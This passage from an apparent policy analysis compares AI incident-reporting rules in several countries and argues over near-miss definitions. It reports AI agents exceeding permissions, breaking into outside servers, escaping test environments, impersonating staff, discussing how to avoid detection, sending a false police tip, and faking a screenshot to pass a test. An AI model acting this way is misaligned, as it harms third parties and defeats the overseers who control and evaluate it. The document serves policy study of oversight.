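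| Israel, money-laundering guidance | suspicion arising from the use of generative AI or deepfakes | financial bodies | set by existing rules, if at all | guidance |

#### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act is the closest of these to the frontier-model laws. The act and its decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Schwab and colleagues found that only South Korea and the EU used a capability threshold or official designation to decide which general-purpose AI to cover. Most of the other jurisdictions rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces, such as images.

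The act has separate categories for "high-performance" and "high-impact" AI. AI is high-performance if its training compute reaches the same threshold as in the American state laws, and high-impact if it is used for certain purposes. According to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, these purposes include assessing schoolchildren, and the government can add other uses that significantly affect life, safety or basic rights.

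Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* contrasts Korea's technical thresholds with the EU's focus on how people use AI. The contrast is accurate for the EU's high-risk rules but not for its rules on models with systemic risk. In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported that no model had yet met Korea's compute threshold. The largest developers' newest models probably do meet it.

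According to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, Article 32 requires companies above the threshold to assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI's lifecycle, have a system to monitor and respond to "AI-related safety incidents", and submit the results of these measures to the science minister. A company could comply by handling an incident well and describing its safety measures later. Schwab and colleagues conclude that neither the act nor the decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents.

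A draft Safety Assurance Notice would change this. According to Baker Botts, companies would have to submit safety results within three months of confirmation that they are covered, one month of a material change or new risk, and seven days of a serious incident. The notice would combine the compute threshold with other risk-based criteria. A similar draft was still out for consultation when Schwab and colleagues finished their mapping. How much the notice adds will depend on how the final version defines "serious". If the definition requires actual harm, it will have the same weakness as the AI Act's.

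South Korea's financial guidelines cover one kind of near miss: financial companies should report an incident that "may occur" if it would pose a systemic risk. But the guidelines are voluntary and apply only to financial companies. A bank might report a dangerous agent while the company that developed the model had no corresponding duty.

#### Japan

The mapping lists no binding Japanese law on general-purpose AI. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline covers incidents involving AI that the government buys. One provision applies to the public body and another to the supplier, so a developer could have to report incidents as a condition of selling to a ministry.

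The lack of legal force may matter less than it seems. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", partly because it affects who wins government contracts. This comes from one interview, though, and a developer that sells only to private customers has less reason to worry about losing government contracts.

#### Brazil

Brazil's binding resolution covers generative AI in the courts. If a judge's AI assistant invented evidence, the resolution might require a report within 72 hours, and an authority could order corrections. One part of the state would be reporting to another, and the model's developer would have no duty under the resolution.

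Brazil's general AI bill would extend reporting to providers, but it has been before the legislature for more than three years. Even if it passes, Article 42 leaves authorities to set the reporting deadline, and they have not done so.

#### India and Israel

India and Israel have mostly added AI to existing reporting systems. In India, the national cybersecurity agency's guidelines list AI-assisted exploitation among the events that must be reported within six hours. This deadline is much shorter than the EU's, but it may not apply to an AI failure that isn't a cyber incident. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial bodies to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. Neither country's reporting duties fall on a model's provider.

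India's one binding rule for private companies applies to online intermediaries, which must report certain material if another law already makes the underlying offence reportable. Intermediaries that fail to act can lose their legal protection for users' content. India's guidelines also propose a national AI incident database with no penalties attached to reporting, and an advisory report for its financial sector likewise recommends a tolerant approach to encourage early disclosure. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that had deliberately left out a penalty for this reason. The approach may bring in more reports from cautious companies, but it does little to get reports from companies that prefer to stay silent.

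### One incident in several countries

Suppose an American developer sells access to a model that exceeds every compute threshold. A customer uses the model to run an agent, which exceeds its permissions, breaks into a payment company's servers and publishes the account details of 40,000 people. Payments stop for a day. Nobody is injured, and losses total $3 million. The table shows what AI-specific rules in each place would require of the developer if this happened there.

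| Place | Does the developer have to report? | Who else might report under AI-related rules? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | probably, without undue delay, because of the large-scale infringement of data protection law | usually nobody until the high-risk rules apply |
| California | probably not, because nobody is injured and the losses are far below $1 billion | nobody |
| South Korea | not yet; within 7 days if the draft notice takes effect and the incident is serious enough | the payment company, voluntarily, if the incident risks becoming systemic |
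| Japan | no, unless it supplied the agent to the government | a public body that used the agent |
| Brazil | no | a court, if the agent worked for the judiciary |
| India | not as the model's provider | a deployer or supplier, within 6 hours |
| Canada or Switzerland | no | nobody |

Under the wider reading of the EU's Code of Practice, the developer should report within five days if it has signed the Code. In every country, ordinary cybersecurity or privacy law may also require the payment company to notify someone.

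If the payment company had blocked the attack, the developer would probably have no duty to report in any country in the table. The payment company might still be expected to report under South Korea's financial guidelines if it feared a systemic incident. If the agent had instead been drafting judgments for a Brazilian court, the 72-hour rule could apply to an error that no other country in the table would require anyone to report.

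Suppose the agent attacks one company in each place during the same week. The EU's AI Office might receive a report from the developer and the Indian agency might receive one from a deployer, while the Canadian government might receive none. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the instruments they surveyed created a body to combine reports from different developers and deployers. The convention's information exchange could eventually help the EU warn other governments that join the convention. But India, Brazil and South Korea have not signed it, and it only encourages members to involve non-members.

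## Arguments for wider and narrower definitions

Most reform proposals would require developers to report more kinds of event. More incidents came to light in autumn 2026, some after long delays. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government a month after discovering the breach, by emailing a general public inbox. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google disclosed this nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Fischer and Presta find that no such breakout has clearly met the definition in the American state laws. According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet their state's definition.

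### A lower tier for near misses

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses. The main argument is that near misses are much more common than accidents, so they provide more to learn from. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, healthcare and cybersecurity. It cites a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. It also cites an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

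A lower tier could burden regulators with many more reports. If the 300-to-1 ratio held for AI, a regulator that now receives ten reports a year would receive another 3,000. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* refers to one account that puts the number of incidents of misaligned behaviour by frontier laboratories' products in the tens of thousands.

Aviation has handled large numbers of reports through its voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million since 1975. Wei and Heim attribute its success partly to the fact that NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs it. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally can't use them to punish anyone. American railways copied the scheme, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of 800 companies took part and some later left.

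AI may turn out to be more like rail than aviation. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete intensely, have been reluctant to share technical data, and lack the labour unions that help run some of aviation's other voluntary schemes. This is a reason to make near-miss reporting mandatory, as GovAI proposes. However, Wei and Heim also note that such schemes are usually voluntary, and that safety researchers agree they should not punish people who report themselves.

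### Triggers based on what an event reveals

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting requirements on how much an event is likely to change what the government or public knows about AI risks. They suggest reporting unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. They argue that because the state laws require so little information, a wider range of events could trigger a brief report, and lawmakers could save the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures.

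The Hugging Face breach would easily qualify. Other cases would be harder to judge, because whether an event is unexpected depends on what the developer expected. A company that predicted its agents would try to escape could argue that an escape was expected and therefore doesn't qualify.

The US government has published a more precise but voluntary definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the federal standards institute NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the current administration's term for advanced AI. In an "SI control incident", an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep it under human oversight, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that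 created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

If an agent escapes but does no damage, the escape would be a near miss under most proposals, but it is a control incident under the federal guidance. Hoefer thinks the unfinished visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted to the State Department also closely resemble a control incident. The agencies leave severity scores to future work, so the guidance does not yet help a company decide which control incidents are minor. This gap is tolerable in voluntary guidance but would be a serious weakness in a law with fines.

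Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the recent incidents happened because the test environments were faulty, not because the models outsmarted the people running them, and that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures. If so, the incidents are weaker evidence of new capabilities than many people assumed. But a reporting trigger based on failed safeguards would cover a badly built test environment as well as a clever escape by a model. Thallam also thinks Congress could plausibly set up incident reporting.

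### Duties before release and below the frontier

GovAI would extend reporting to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would make the most difference in the EU, where duties generally depend on release. An earlier paper, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), classes frontier AI development as "security-critical", alongside civilian nuclear power, aviation and some life-sciences research. But it proposes a mandatory system only for incidents after deployment, which might exclude break-ins by unreleased models.

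In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that reporting should cover smaller and openly available models. They are more concerned about a University of Toronto demonstration in June 2026 than about the Hugging Face breach. The Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download and run could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices.

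Requiring developers to report incidents would work poorly here, because the developer of a downloadable model usually can't see what people do with their copies. Victims and security researchers would have to supply much of the information. Aviation again offers a precedent, this time for collecting reports through several channels. According to a study that Wei and Heim cite, American reporting systems capture an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, and the rest come through at least ten others.

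### Rules that regulators can update

Arnold and Llerena expect the list of important events to change as people understand the technology better, so they would give regulators a narrow power to revise it. New York's new office already has some power of this kind.

But rulemaking can be slow. In 2022 Congress passed CIRCIA, which requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents once the government has issued detailed rules. In November 2026 the rule was still awaiting White House review, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). A law that lets regulators update definitions may therefore need to set a deadline for doing so, as well as limits that let companies predict what they might have to report.

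### Periodic reports and legal protection

Arnold and Llerena would let companies report many events periodically, as anonymous totals. Companies could then concentrate on fixing a problem when it happens, and nobody would suffer for finding one. But victims would learn nothing from a total, and Wei and Heim warn that anonymity can make follow-up investigations difficult or impossible. Totals seem suitable for minor failures inside a company, but not for an attack on someone else's servers.

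Hoefer writes that a detailed, candid report of what failed and when engineers knew about it helps prevent the next incident, but could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if courts could not obtain them.

GovAI suggests piloting "safe harbor" rules, which limit the legal consequences of reporting. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* makes a similar suggestion and adds that developers joining a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. Such protection should arguably cover only the report. If it also covered the underlying conduct, a company could escape liability for a careless test by reporting it quickly.

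Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both encourage learning and hold companies responsible, because fines discourage candour. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. Yet mandatory reporting can improve behaviour. They cite a study of American state laws, which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%.

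### Shared criteria for escalation

An incident in one country may need a response from several. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues developed criteria for identifying such incidents. They started with 27 possible factors from AI laws, incident databases and other industries, reduced them to eight, and applied these to ten documented cases. The outcome for each case was to "escalate" it to international coordination, "alert" other countries, or "discard" it.

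Several of the criteria follow rules in other fields:

- **Public health.** Under World Health Organization rules, a country must report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. Gomez and colleagues would likewise escalate AI help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of weights and loss of developer control without waiting for harm.
- **Banking.** The EU's DORA requires financial firms to combine incidents with the same root cause. Its thresholds include 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses.
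- **Aviation.** International rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame.

If an agent attacked 50 small companies and each lost €40,000, the attacks would count as one €2 million loss under a rule like DORA's, well above the financial threshold.

In the test, five cases were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. Combining related events mattered most for the sexualised images that users made with xAI's chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might be a moderate harm, but together they were a severe one. The near-miss criterion covered an exposed database from a platform for AI agents, which held 1.5 million access tokens but had caused little actual damage.

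The researchers discarded the case of an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Asking about causation at the start is a weakness because it could exclude a dangerous near miss before anyone has investigated it. The researchers also judged only ten cases, and they acknowledge that other people might judge them differently.

Harms that have no clear beginning pose a further problem. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but no single conversation is obviously the incident. Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banks, which monitor fraud losses and act when they exceed a set tolerance. A developer would report an abnormal rise in the rate of harm. This requires an agreed way of counting such cases, which developers don't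 yet have.

### The case for narrow definitions

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* gives the fullest industry argument. The forum's members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it represents companies that would have to file many of the reports, but its argument still deserves weight. The forum shares the worry that too many reports would hide the serious ones, and adds that vague definitions would lead companies to classify the same event differently, so their figures could not be compared.

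The forum prefers to keep near misses in voluntary channels, where companies can exchange early warnings without fear of penalties. If discussing a failure with competitors triggered a duty to report it, companies would discuss less. In March 2025, the forum's members signed an agreement to share certain safety information, which the forum credits with concrete improvements. But the first stage only connected members with one another and was not designed to inform victims or regulators, so its success doesn't show that a voluntary system would inform them.

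Detailed incident reports could also give attackers useful information. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and a detailed report on such a flaw would be dangerous until someone fixed it. But Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) show in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that leaving out details can hinder investigators, who may need an agent's activity logs, its written reasoning and information about its tools to find out what went wrong. The researchers distinguish between what companies should put in a report and what they should keep for investigators who ask. This would reduce the risk of leaks while preserving the evidence.

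The objection that reporting rules discourage rigorous testing is harder to answer. A developer that gives its agents difficult, realistic tasks will have more failures to report than one that barely tests them. If reports bring fines and bad publicity, the simplest response is to make tests easier. Minimum testing requirements, which Arnold and Llerena favour, would help, but a law can specify the number of tests more easily than their difficulty. Exempting failures that stay inside a properly contained test would also help.

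Broad duties would especially burden small organisations. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an October incident at Trajectory Labs, a small evaluation firm. The firm gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI, tried to attack its database and impersonated its staff. Part of the problem was a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Unlike a large laboratory, a small firm may have nobody else to assign to monitoring tests and writing reports.

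Wei and Heim cite a US government count of at least 45 cyber incident reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies. A new AI reporting requirement would add to these duplicate duties unless lawmakers let one report satisfy several laws.

The forum also objects to deadlines that assume a company has finished its analysis. OpenAI's apology to Australia suggests a compromise, because the company admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before its investigation ended. Letting companies report in stages, as the EU's Code of Practice does, would give both sides most of what they want.

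The objections are strongest against a duty to report every anomaly and weaker against a clearly defined duty to report only near misses that could have been severe.

### How companies could game a definition

Companies sometimes avoid a duty by describing an event so that the duty doesn't apply. When American regulators investigated car defects under unclear disclosure rules, manufacturers denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the problems it had denied.

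An AI developer could similarly call an escape a research finding. The state laws exclude deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so a company might write test plans broad enough to cover almost anything an agent does. A regulator could check what the company specifically predicted in the plan and whether the agent affected anything outside the test. The federal definition has a similar weakness because it covers only "uninstructed" actions. Trajectory Labs told its agents never to stop, and a less candid company might claim that this instruction covered the attack.

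Technical exemptions can also let companies avoid reporting. Some American states exempted stolen data from breach notification if it was encrypted, and companies failed to report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

A company can also stay under a reporting threshold by splitting one event into several. It might treat each test run or each victim as a separate incident, none large enough to report. A rule like DORA's, which combines events with a common cause, would prevent this.

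The simplest way for a firm to avoid reporting incidents is to know less about them. Wei and Heim cite evidence that firms sometimes keep fewer records because they fear litigation. Firms can also be slow to detect incidents without any bad intent. Hoefer writes that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 and that the company did not detect it until late September. GovAI therefore wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve. When an outside firm tests a model, the firm and the developer might each expect the other to report an incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

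### A draft definition of a near miss

A definition that tried to meet these objections might read:

> A near miss is an event during the development, testing or use of a frontier model in which an AI agent built on the model takes an action that (a) the agent's operator did not specifically authorise; (b) affects a system or person outside the agent's task, or disables or evades monitoring; (c) the operator's safeguards do not block; and (d) could realistically have caused serious harm to people, property or essential services. Events with the same cause count as one near miss.

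The word "specifically" prevents a company from relying on a general instruction such as "never give up". The condition about safeguards excludes the many attempts that a filter stops. An event that caused serious harm would fall under the existing definitions, and if the harm was disputed, one report could satisfy both duties.

| Event | Near miss? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | yes | agents controlled servers that many organisations use |
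| Claude's break-ins during tests | mostly yes | agents stole credentials, released malicious code and deleted records |
| AISI's test | yes | malicious code reached real people, who stopped it |
| false police tip | probably | police might have acted against an innocent person |
| RubyGems | disputed | yes if agents tried to exploit the registry, no if they only read public information |
| Medicare statistics portal | unclear | depends on what the agent could reach or change |
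| Trajectory Labs' test | doubtful | the attack reached a live website, but serious harm was unlikely |
| German wiki | doubtful | agents discussed avoiding detection, but serious harm was unlikely |
| visa applications | no | officials processed none, and serious harm was unlikely |
| a model fakes a screenshot to pass a test | no | no realistic serious harm |
| an agent tries a forbidden web address and a filter blocks it | no | the safeguard worked |
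| a model breaks into a practice server | no | the operator authorised it |

As Arnold and Llerena recount, the fake screenshot comes from a test by METR, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Reporting every such case would produce the flood of reports that the forum fears. AISI's test, by contrast, would lead to one report instead of 19, but AISI and the models' developers would still need a rule about who files it.

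The most worrying omission is the German wiki, which the serious-harm condition probably excludes. Removing that condition would bring in the wiki, the visa applications and Trajectory Labs' test, and would make the definition similar to the federal one, but it would also bring in many trivial events. A compromise would be to require prompt reports of events that meet all four conditions and a quarterly count of those that meet only the first three, with a short description of any in the count that show a new way of evading oversight.

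Companies would contest the phrase "could realistically have caused" the most. Lawmakers could make its application more predictable with a short list of events that always qualify, such as gaining administrator access to another organisation's servers or releasing malicious code to the public. The list would need regular updates, and a company could still try to stop just short of a listed event.
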